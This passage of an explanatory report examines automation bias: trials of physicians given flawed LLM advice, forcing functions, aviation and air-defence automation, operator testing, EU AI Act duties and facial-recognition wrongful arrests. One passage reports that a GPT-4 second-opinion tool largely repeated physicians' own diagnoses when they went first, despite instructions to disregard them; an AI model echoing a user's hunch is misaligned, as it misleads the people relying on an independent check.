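A description of typical errors is a short version of the limit statement, placed where the doctor needs it: "This software misses about one in four collapsed lungs on bedside images." This tells doctors what kind of error to look for. The warning should appear only on bedside images, because doctors would soon treat a warning on every image as another disclaimer. Most of the work falls to the provider, which has to run the bedside test and repeat it after updates.

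A randomised trial from June 2026 tested a cruder description (the model's overall accuracy) together with a warning for each case. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) recruited 72 physicians trained in AI. According to Lahore University of Management Sciences, which registered the trial, participants had to be registered doctors in Pakistan with at least ten hours of training in using a language model, including practice in evaluating its output.

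Each physician worked through six written cases, in random order, in a supervised session planned to last about 75 minutes. For every case they could open a recommendation that ChatGPT-5.1 had produced in advance, so everyone saw the same text. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate and clinically significant errors. The control group saw the recommendations alone. The treatment group saw two additional cues:

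- At the top of the panel was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, to remind physicians that it makes mistakes.
- Beside each recommendation was a percentage with a traffic light. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) had each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the percentage was the average.

The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. If the usual accuracy were 85%, for example, ratings of 90%, 80% and 70% would average 80% and turn the light red, while ratings of 95%, 90% and 100% would average 95% and turn it orange.

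Reviewers who did not know which group a physician belonged to then scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the findings for and against them, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. Qazi and colleagues report that the treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, P = 0.016).

This is encouraging, especially as the physicians already had training, but the interval includes effects too small to matter much. The score combines several parts of the reasoning, so 7.6 points doesn't mean that 7.6% more patients got the right diagnosis. The score also doesn't separate errors caught from good advice rejected. Every physician in the treatment group saw both cues, so we can't tell whether the accuracy figure contributed anything.

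The control group also had less information. The traffic light was in effect a second opinion from three models, so part of the benefit may come from that opinion rather than from physicians thinking more carefully. Its value depends on whether the models detect the errors. Deliberate errors may be easier to detect than natural ones, which the models may also make. A hospital that copies the design should first check how often the light turns red on real mistakes and on correct recommendations. Half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, so a red light was far more likely to be justified there than it would be on a ward.

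### A required step before the answer appears

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they accept a suggestion. Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them in the meal experiment. In one, people had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion. In another, they made their own choice first and could then change it. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while an on-screen message told them that the AI was processing the image. The researchers analysed data from 199 people recruited online, who each used two of the designs.

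The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation shown at once | Required step first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

With a required step, people accepted the AI's wrong choice 48% of the time, down from 64%. They still did much worse on these questions than people who had no AI. The three steps did not differ significantly, so a plain delay may work about as well as asking for an answer.

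In the first row of the table, the improvement on questions where the AI was wrong should have raised the overall score by almost five points, but it rose by only one. The published averages imply that accuracy on questions where the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. This is a rough calculation from rounded figures, but it suggests that the steps also kept people from using some good advice.

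Later experiments have tried gentler versions. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. They received an AI suggestion with a full explanation, a partial explanation or none. The partial explanations, which left people to work out the rest, reduced over-reliance on incorrect suggestions. Bokov and colleagues summarise a 2026 randomised trial in which physicians got the AI's opinion before or after giving their own. Both orders improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, so doctors can evidently benefit from AI without having to answer first.

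### Is friction always safer?

Many people find it obvious that slowing operators down makes them safer, and there is a serious philosophical case for it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of automation bias. In the weak kind, the operator follows the system without looking at available evidence that contradicts it, like a doctor who never examined the patient. In the strong kind, the operator looks at that evidence and follows the system anyway, like a doctor who heard the faint breath sounds but believed the green box. The paper argues that such a doctor has stopped exercising the judgement that was the reason for having a human there.

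They propose deliberate friction in two forms. A "reflection machine" shows the operator questions, such as whether there is another way to interpret the image. A "defeater" displays a reason to doubt the output. It can challenge the data behind the output ("This patient was lying flat") or offer evidence for a different conclusion ("The nurse recorded faint breath sounds on the left"). Jovchevski and colleagues prefer contrary evidence for countering automation bias. A challenge to the data seems more useful when a limit is undocumented or forgotten, because it applies even when no contrary evidence exists.

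Jovchevski and colleagues concede several objections. Friction suits decisions that allow some time for reflection, which excludes many emergencies. Operators may learn to click through the questions, though questions that vary and respond to what the operator writes would make this harder. Too many defeaters could overload people or lead them to ignore them all. They also observe that organisations often put friction in the wrong place, by demanding a long justification from anyone who overrides the system but none from anyone who accepts its output. A hospital could drop that requirement at no expense and save its doctors time.

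The more basic reply is that friction causes under-reliance. Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge research on "algorithm aversion", in which people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes avoid it even when it performs better than they do. Displaying a flaw beside every output might well produce the same reaction.

Whether that matters depends on how often the system is wrong. Let $e$ be the share of cases on which it is wrong, $g$ the accuracy that people gain on those cases because of the extra step, and $l$ the accuracy they lose on the rest. The step improves overall accuracy only if

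$$e\,g > (1-e)\,l, \quad\text{or}\quad e > \frac{l}{g+l}$$

In the meal experiment, $g$ was 19 points and $l$ was about five, so the step helped only if the AI was wrong on more than about 21% of questions. The AI was wrong on 25%. If it had been wrong on 5%, the same behaviour would have lowered accuracy by almost four points.

The same can happen at the hospital. Suppose that making doctors answer first raises the share of wrong advice they resist from 65% to 80%. Committing to an answer also makes them more reluctant to change it, so the share of correct advice they adopt falls from 64% to 50%. As before, doctors working alone would find three-quarters of the collapsed lungs, whether or not the software finds them.

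| Collapsed lungs found, out of 100 | Bedside images | Standing images |
|---|---|---|
| Result shown at once | 81 | 89 |
| Doctor answers first | 81 | 86 |

On bedside images, the gain and loss from friction cancel out. On standing images, where the software misses only 4% of collapses, the design with friction misses three more. A doctor who rejects a correct alarm also misses a collapsed lung, so friction is not always safer. If accepting a wrong output does far more harm than rejecting a right one, friction is worthwhile at a much lower error rate. At ten times the harm, the error rate above which friction helps in the meal experiment would fall from 21% to under 3%.

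A 30-second wait on each of 200 images also adds 100 minutes to a shift, while other patients are waiting. Annoyance is harder to quantify. Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, and that the benefits went mainly to people who enjoy mental effort. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a review of more than 100 studies that found people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks, so those who enjoy it may be a minority. Staff who dislike a required step will look for ways around it, such as typing "normal" for every first answer, and the step would then delay them without making them think.

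### Airbus and Boeing

Airline pilots are a good test of whether well-trained operators can cope with any interface, because they train heavily and regulators watch them closely. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the two main manufacturers of large passenger aircraft, which have opposite philosophies about who should have the final say.

Airbus uses hard limits, which let the pilot steer freely within the safe flight range but block commands that would cause structural damage or loss of control. Boeing uses soft limits. Its software warns the pilot, who can override the warning even if the aircraft then leaves the safe range. An Airbus pilot can therefore reasonably rely on the software to prevent some mistakes that a Boeing pilot has to prevent personally.

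Both approaches have excellent safety records, but each tends to fail in its own way. In 2009, ice on parts of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus, caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot switched off. The crew's actions then stalled the aircraft, and it crashed into the Atlantic. The system had correctly warned of the stall, but the warning was of little use because it came among so many other alerts that the pilots struggled to understand what was happening. This illustrates the worry about too many defeaters. Stalls were rare because the automation normally prevented them, and some critics thought this protection had made pilots too dependent on the automation.

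Boeing did not tell pilots enough about MCAS, software it added to the 737 MAX to keep the aircraft stable. Pilots could override MCAS, but Boeing explained it poorly, even though one of the company's own principles was to design around pilots' past training and experience. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. US investigators found that pilots had not responded to MCAS as Boeing's safety analysis assumed they would.

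A few accidents can't show how much more an Airbus pilot relies on automation than a Boeing pilot does, and Kahn and colleagues do not claim that either philosophy is better. They recommend that manufacturers choose one, apply it consistently and tell users about any exception. The same advice applies to the X-ray software. If it has always refused bedside images, doctors learn that any result on the screen is within its limits. If an update replaces the refusal with a small orange warning, some doctors will keep making that assumption, especially those with more experience of the old version.

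### Choosing a design

Several rows of the table below can apply to one system. Errors on bedside images are frequent, serious and hard for a junior doctor to check, so the hospital would need a specific warning and a radiologist on call. It might also require the doctor to answer first, if its own seeded test shows a net gain. Errors on standing images are rare, so the hospital would probably do best to leave the screen unchanged for those.

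| When errors are | A reasonable choice | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | Show the output at once, and add a specific warning only for kinds of input that the system handles badly | Operators get little practice at noticing errors |
| Frequent | If the errors have a known pattern, describe it on the affected cases. If they have none, rely on whichever is more accurate alone, the operator or the system | The provider has to test for patterns, and operators may assume that cases without a warning are safe |
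| Costly | Ask for the operator's own answer first, and send disagreements to a second person, provided that accepting a wrong output is worse than rejecting a right one | Slower work, annoyed staff and some correct advice rejected |
| Hard to check | Show a tested confidence score or a plain "not sure", avoid long explanations, and name someone who can check | Doubtful cases wait for a specialist |

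## Choosing and training operators

The hospital has to decide who may use the software and what to teach them beforehand. Doctors must be able to read bedside images to benefit from a warning about them, and they must know when to call the on-call radiologist.

An operator needs to be able to do the task unaided, to know how the system fails, and to decide in each case whether to check its output. A good radiologist may have all three skills, which makes them easy to confuse, but weakness in each leads to a different error.

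| What the doctor lacks | What the doctor does with a wrong "no collapsed lung" result at the bedside | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at the task itself | Doubts the result, examines the image and still misses the collapse | Practice at reading bedside images without the software |
| Knowledge of how the software fails | Spends the available time checking standing images with low confidence scores | The limit statement, with examples of missed collapses |
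| Judgement about when to check | Knows about the bedside problem, but accepts the green box at four in the morning | Practice on realistic cases, and enough time to check |

Operators can also rely on the software too little. A doctor who overrates their own reading, or thinks the software fails more often than it does, will overrule correct alarms.

### Trained physicians and planted errors

Before their trial of on-screen nudges, Qazi and colleagues tested how trained physicians handle bad advice they are free to ignore. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically.

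Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. Half saw ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered, while the other half saw recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. Three physicians then scored the answers blind, using much the same criteria as in the nudge trial.

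| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups saw unaltered advice. If the whole loss came from the other three, the reasoning score on those fell by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The advice could not mislead physicians who never opened it, so the loss among those who read it was probably larger.

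The trial doesn't show that the training was useless. As *Augmentation or erosion* points out, the trial had no untrained group, and untrained physicians might have lost twice as much. A hospital could find out whether the training helps by training a randomly chosen half of its doctors first, and then giving some doctors in each half good advice and others flawed advice.

The trial also compared physicians who received flawed advice with physicians who received good advice, and it had no group without advice. Physicians who saw a planted error therefore lost a helpful recommendation as well as gaining a harmful one. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports another trial in Pakistan, in which trained physicians who had only conventional resources scored 42.6%. If the cases in the two trials were about equally hard, the physicians with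 flawed advice still did much better than they would have done without the tool, but this is a guess because nobody tested such a group on the same cases. A hospital deciding whether to offer the tool at all would need a comparison with that group more than the published one.

### How far experience protects

*Augmentation or erosion* reviews a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the best-known test of whether expertise protects people from bad advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

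| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the software's suggestions were right, inexperienced radiologists did almost as well as very experienced ones. A hospital that assessed its staff only on such cases could easily conclude that a junior doctor using the software is as safe as a senior one. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists did better than the beginners, but even they got more than half of the ratings wrong. The effect is probably smaller in routine work, because 30% of the later suggestions in the experiment were wrong and no patient depended on the answers.

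Software assistance can also harm the performance of skilled readers more than that of less skilled ones. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites an older analysis of software that marks suspicious areas on medical images. The software raised the share of cancers found by the least discriminating readers by 1.6 percentage points, but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six most discriminating. A plausible explanation is that the best readers can find cancers the software misses, but only if they keep searching the areas it hasn't marked.

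A missing alarm can mislead operators just as a false one can. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers detected a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small and included unusually many AI errors, but its readers were in a similar position to the doctor looking at a green box.

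A doctor with the expertise to reach an independent answer may still accept the software's answer without working one out first. Training can teach doctors which images need that effort. It helps much less when the software's errors have no known pattern, or when a shift leaves only 20 seconds for each image.

### Good advice that goes unused

A course that teaches operators only to distrust AI could also do harm, because physicians already leave good advice unused. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) reports a late 2023 trial in which 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for the others, and chance could explain the difference. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

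The comparison somewhat favors GPT-4, because the researchers refined their prompt over several rounds, while five of the 25 physicians with access had never used a language model before. Still, the physicians evidently could have gotten more from the model than they did. Goh and colleagues suggest that training in prompting might help. But the physicians may instead have seen the right answer and dismissed it because it contradicted their first impression. The trial tested neither explanation, and they call for different training, since a lesson in writing prompts won't help someone who has already read the correct diagnosis and rejected it.

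*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same cases and scoring scheme to test a different way of working. The researchers set up GPT-4 to assess each case itself, compare its assessment with the physician's, list the disagreements and criticise each diagnosis. Of the 70 physicians, some saw the AI's assessment first, and others gave their own first. The AI-first group scored 85% and the physician-first group 82%, compared with 75% for physicians using conventional resources alone. The AI alone averaged 87%.

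The study had no separate control group. The 75% comes from the first answers of the physicians who later got the AI's opinion, so part of their gain may reflect a second look at the case. The AI did not always help. In the physician-first group, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

These physicians had only a short demonstration and a reminder that the output could contain errors. Everett and colleagues credit the redesigned system for the improvement over the 2023 trial. Familiarity with generative AI may also have contributed, since 39% of their participants used it at least weekly, compared with 16% in the earlier trial.

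Their transcripts suggest that an AI asked for a second opinion may simply repeat the operator's hunch if the operator includes it. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, but only 3% of the time when the AI did, even though the model was instructed to disregard the physician's answer. Any course could teach operators to submit the case without their hunch, which takes no extra effort.

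Training may help operators use good advice, but the evidence is indirect. In the trial in Pakistan with the 42.6% baseline, physicians who could use a language model scored 71.4%, an adjusted gain of 27.5 points. The model alone scored another 11.5 points higher. Training may not explain why the physicians' gain was far larger than the two points in the US trial. Both groups in Pakistan had been trained, and physicians who start at 42.6% have much more room to improve than those who start at 74%. Bokov and colleagues note that in meta-analyses from 2026, clinicians with language models outperformed those without them on several diagnostic measures, but the size of the benefit varied and publication bias was a substantial risk.

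### Losing unaided skill

The hospital most needs a doctor's own skill on images that the software handles badly, and routine use of the software might weaken that skill. The main evidence comes from a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. The AI marks possible growths on the video during the procedure.

*Augmentation or erosion* covers only colonoscopies performed without AI, in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it. The 19 endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Two of the researchers told GI & Hepatology News, in an article on The Hospitalist's website, that every participant had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and that the drop appeared in several centres and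 among most of the endoscopists.

The researchers did not assign the procedures at random, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. The patients who still had a colonoscopy without AI may have differed from earlier patients, and three months is short enough for seasonal changes to matter. HMP Global Learning Network quotes the researchers as concluding only that continuous exposure "might reduce" detection.

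In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 procedures. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
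| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced group improved while using AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse at the end than at the start. This is reassuring, but three of the inexperienced endoscopists performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. The group also gained many months of ordinary experience during the study, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

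The two results can both be right. In Poland, the endoscopists were still using AI on other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas in Norway the AI was no longer in use. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear after people stop using the system. But in a hospital that keeps using its software, as in Poland, the loss could last as long as the software is in use.

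Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". The hospital could try having doctors practice regularly without the software. It could use archived images with confirmed diagnoses, so that no current patient goes without the software's help, and record each doctor's detection rate to see whether it changes.

### Patriot and AEGIS

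How people use a system also depends on what their organisation rewards and has them practise. Kahn and colleagues compare two American air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both track incoming aircraft and missiles, and both can fire without human input while a person stands by to stop them. The Army and Navy staffed these systems and trained their operators quite differently.

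Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for the Patriot missile defence system, because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics said crews practised rote drills more than judgement. Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War gave crews another reason to trust it. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, the system misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. Some of the incidents happened in semi-automatic mode, in which a person had to confirm the engagement and did. This approval step added little protection because the crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system.

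The Navy favored human decisions. Several qualified sailors work on identifying each aircraft, even when AEGIS could do it automatically, and a 1991 training manual warns that the identification equipment may malfunction. Yet in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian ships, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The crew reported a descending military aircraft, although AEGIS had correctly shown a climbing civilian one.

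Patriot's crews accepted incorrect output and the Vincennes crew failed to use correct output, but the services' policies alone don't explain these disasters. The Vincennes crew was under extreme stress, and the 1991 manual was written after the shootdown, so it isn't evidence of what that crew had learned. Kahn and colleagues conclude only that neither approach removes the risk, and that organisations should review their policies as the technology and their own priorities change.

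The hospital makes similar choices, perhaps without noticing. If managers praise doctors mainly for clearing the queue, doctors will learn to accept the software's results, whatever they were taught in training. If the hospital disciplines a doctor for one missed collapse, others may start ordering a second scan for everyone.

### What the rules require of people

Existing rules require or recommend competent operators but give little guidance on how to judge competence. Under item MAP 3.4 of NIST's voluntary framework, organisations should define, assess and document their processes for making operators and practitioners proficient with a system's performance and trustworthiness, along with relevant technical standards and certifications. Because this includes assessment, a record that someone attended a course would not be enough. NIST doesn't set a number of training hours or a pass mark.

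Article 4 of the EU's AI Act covers AI literacy and is not limited to high-risk systems. Its original version, which applied from February 2025, required providers and deployers to take measures to give staff sufficient AI literacy, considering their background and the setting in which they use AI. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed in the Digital Omnibus to replace this requirement with a duty on itself and member states to encourage AI literacy. An amendment to Article 4 took effect in July 2026, so training guides written earlier may be out of date, and employers should check the current wording.

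Articles 14 and 26 apply to high-risk systems, and the Digital Omnibus delayed them on the same timetable as Article 13. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, overseers must be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. (These duties can also matter in a claim for damages.)

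Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise Article 14 because it requires that people can be aware of automation bias but does not expressly require anyone to reduce it. A provider might conclude that a notice about the bias is enough. Yet flawed advice lowered the scores of the physicians in Pakistan even though they had spent 20 hours on a course that included critical evaluation of AI output.

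The duty also falls mainly on the party with less control over the causes of automation bias. The X-ray company controls the screen and the instructions, but the hospital controls workload, staffing and most of the training. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read Articles 14 and 26 together, so that deployers must also address automation bias, and that "effectively" in Article 14 should require measures that work.

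Enforcement would be difficult even on that reading. One wrong decision rarely proves bias, because the doctor might have made the same mistake without the software. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the working conditions and records, such as timestamps showing how long each decision took. They also warn that a provider could comply by making operators so doubtful that they reject good output. They propose that technical standards under the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI, including biases other than automation bias. Testing each oversight arrangement with real people would be the most thorough check, but they doubt lawmakers will require anything so expensive for every high-risk system.

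### Testing people on samples of their work

Without waiting for a standard, a hospital can give candidates a work-sample test, in which they do part of the actual job with the AI available. The usual alternative is to ask people how good they are with AI. Peh and colleagues cite a review of 16 AI literacy scales, only three of which measured performance. They also cite research that found a person's ability with AI to be distinct from their ability alone, which is a reason to test both.

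The main difficulty is that the AI may complete the task by itself. Peh and colleagues call the success rate of the best low-effort strategy, such as submitting the AI's answer unchanged, the "AI floor". If the floor is $c$, and a person with skill $\theta$ would succeed through that skill with probability $F(\theta)$, their total chance of success is

$$P(\theta)=c+(1-c)\,F(\theta)$$

If copying the AI's answer succeeds with probability $c$, this floor multiplies the information that a question gives about the person by $1-c/P(\theta)$, where $P(\theta)$ is the person's total chance of success. Suppose copying succeeds 60% of the time, and a doctor has a 50% chance of succeeding through skill. The doctor's total chance is then 80%, so the question gives only a quarter of the information it would if copying never worked. An examiner would need about four such questions to learn as much as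 from one that the AI always gets wrong.

The hospital's seeded test has the same problem. If the software is wrong on ten of 40 images, a doctor who accepts every output without looking at the images scores 75%, which is enough to pass if the overall pass mark is 70%. Candidates should have to pass separately on the images the software gets right and the images it gets wrong.

A test for the X-ray software could examine each skill in turn:

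- With the software off, the doctor reads a set of bedside and standing images.
- The doctor sees descriptions of patients and images, without results, and says which ones the instructions cover and what errors to expect.
- With the software on, the doctor works through seeded cases under time pressure and can refer only a few to a radiologist. The examiner records how many of the referred results were actually wrong.

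Ten seeded errors may be enough to compare groups of doctors, but they are too few to decide whether one doctor may work nights. Suppose the pass mark is seven errors caught out of ten. A doctor who catches 80% of errors in the long run would fail about 12% of the time, and one who catches only half would pass about 17% of the time. With 30 errors and a pass mark of 20, those figures fall to about 3% and 5%. The longer test takes four hours if there is one error in every four images and each image takes two minutes.

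Peh and colleagues recommend that a serious failure cap the score instead of taking off a few points. A doctor who accepts a "no collapsed lung" result on an image with a large, obvious collapse would then fail, however well they did on the rest.

In trial gradings of Peh and colleagues' own test, one of 155 candidates who copied the AI's answers reached the passing standard. That is encouraging, but they keep the questions secret and have not yet shown that high scorers do better work. The score a candidate can get by copying also changes with the model. If an update to the X-ray software fixes half of the seeded errors, the old test becomes much easier to pass by copying, so the hospital would have to choose new images before using it again.

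## Preventing use outside the documented limits

A doctor can pass all of these tests and then use the software for a job its makers never intended. Suppose the company sells the X-ray software to move urgent images up a radiologist's queue. During a busy winter, the emergency department starts sending patients home whenever the box is green. The software, screen and manual are the same, but a patient with a collapsed lung that the software misses now goes home instead of waiting a little longer for a radiologist.

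### How an output changes its purpose

People use AI systems outside their documented limits in several ways. A detective treats an AI-generated lead as proof. A judge uses a score meant for planning treatment to choose a sentence. A doctor signs an AI-drafted note after a quick glance, and the next doctor takes it for a record of what a colleague observed. A hospital buys software meant for adults, then starts using it on children.

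An output can end up being used outside its documented limits without anyone acting in bad faith. Each person who passes it on may drop a qualification, and the next person can't tell that it is missing. Yu and Wessler describe an extreme case from Maryland in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*. In December 2019 and January 2020, someone impersonated bank customers in three counties and withdrew thousands of dollars from their accounts. A bank investigator sent a security camera image to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran the image through facial recognition software and replied with the name and photo of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma.

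The bank investigator told police in the first county that facial recognition software had identified Williams, but not who had run the search or how. Police in the other two counties read only that the suspect was "recognized" as Williams, "a suspect in" the first county's investigation. Because this left out the software, the software's match looked like another police force's conclusion. Williams spent six months in jail. Yu and Wessler work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents Williams, so this is one side's account.

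### What the rules say about a face match

Facial recognition software turns the face in a "probe" image into numbers, compares them with the numbers for photos in a database, and returns the closest candidates. It can return lookalikes whether or not the culprit is in the database.

The New York City Police Department (NYPD) policy *Facial Recognition* (2026) requires a trained investigator to compare each candidate face with the probe image, other investigators to review the choice, and a supervisor to approve it. The detective on the case must then find other evidence before making an arrest. The report of a possible match includes a notice that the match alone does not establish probable cause, the level of evidence US police need for an arrest. The vendor Clearview AI disclaims any guarantee of accuracy on its website, according to Futurism's *Panopticon Problems*.

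The reason for the caution is that a search of a large database can return mostly strangers even if the software rarely makes mistakes. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons, and the database holds photos of 10 million people. A search will then return about ten strangers. If the culprit is in the database and also matches, one of about 11 candidates is the right person, and if the culprit isn't in the database, all the candidates are wrong.

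A facial recognition score measures how alike two images are, not the probability that a suspect is guilty, so a detective cannot determine guilt from the score alone. Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* reports that the software returned a "93 percent match" for Robert Dillon. Prosecutors filed no charges against him.

### From match to arrest

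Police rarely arrest someone on a facial recognition match alone. More often they add evidence that the match itself has contaminated. Dillon lived more than 300 miles from the crime scene, but a restaurant employee picked his photo out of a lineup. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* quotes the ACLU as saying that police got a warrant using only the match and that identification. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to lineups of this kind.

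A lineup seems like an independent check because a human witness makes the choice. But the software has already selected someone who looks like the culprit, and the witness is choosing by looks too. How much the witness's choice should count depends on how often they would pick an innocent suspect:

$$\text{odds after the pick}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{P(\text{pick}\mid\text{culprit})}{P(\text{pick}\mid\text{innocent suspect})}$$

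A lineup is always weaker evidence when the suspect is there because of a resemblance. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent before the lineup, and witnesses pick the real culprit 70% of the time. If police found the suspect through a phone record, an innocent suspect would probably look no more like the culprit than the others in the lineup. If witnesses picked such a person 7% of the time, a pick would multiply the odds of guilt by ten, raising the probability from 50% to 91%. If the software found the suspect, an innocent one would be a lookalike, whom witnesses might pick 50% of the time, and a pick would raise the probability only to 58%.

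In other cases, including Kimberlee Williams's, the only confirmation was an officer's opinion that the two photos looked similar. Officers also overlooked evidence against the match. Yu and Wessler note that Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking, and that police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else. Trevis Williams, whom the NYPD arrested in April 2025, is eight inches taller than the man police were looking for.

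### How many wrongful arrests

Published counts of wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in the United States vary. OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025), a summary of a Washington Post investigation, reports at least eight as of January 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine as of March 2026. Yu and Wessler name 14 people arrested between 2019 and 2025, and ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest* raises the number to 15.

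The real number is almost certainly higher. The Legal Aid Society, which defends people who can't afford a lawyer, has seen seven such arrests in New York over five years, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* (2026). Yu and Wessler list only one NYPD arrest. If Legal Aid uses the same definition, its other cases would bring the national total to about 20. People also can't trace an arrest to the software unless they learn that police used it, and Yu and Wessler say police in Maryland concealed its use from the court.

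Nobody can calculate an error rate from these counts, because many searches lead to no arrest and some wrongly arrested people may never have proved their innocence. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), citing the news site Patch, reports that the NYPD's Intelligence Division alone ran about 26,000 facial recognition analyses in 2025.

### Settlements, laws and rulings

Detroit has made the clearest change in practice. Its police wrongly arrested three of the people on the ACLU's list, including Robert Williams, who sued. Under a 2024 settlement, officers can no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo lineup. Searches have fallen by 91% since 2023, according to the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026), an AI-generated summary. None of the later arrests on the list happened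 in Detroit. This is encouraging, but the numbers are small, and the drop in searches may have helped as much as the warrant rule.

Indiana has enacted a similar rule, and a committee in New Jersey has advanced a bill that would limit the use of matches in warrants. More than 20 cities and other jurisdictions have banned police use of the technology altogether.

Courts are also setting limits. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio sue the detective who arrested him for check fraud. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the police department's own policy already treated face recognition matches only as leads. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the case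 has not gone to trial. An Ohio judge suppressed evidence from a murder investigation because the search warrant depended on a Clearview match, and prosecutors appealed the ruling.

### State v. Loomis and written warnings

The same problem arose in the sentencing of Eric Loomis in Wisconsin. Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a 2013 drive-by shooting, though he denied taking part in the shooting. His pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, commercial software that estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime. Its developers intended it mainly to help corrections staff decide on treatment and supervision, but the judge mentioned the high scores when sentencing Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, partly because the company behind COMPAS kept its method secret.

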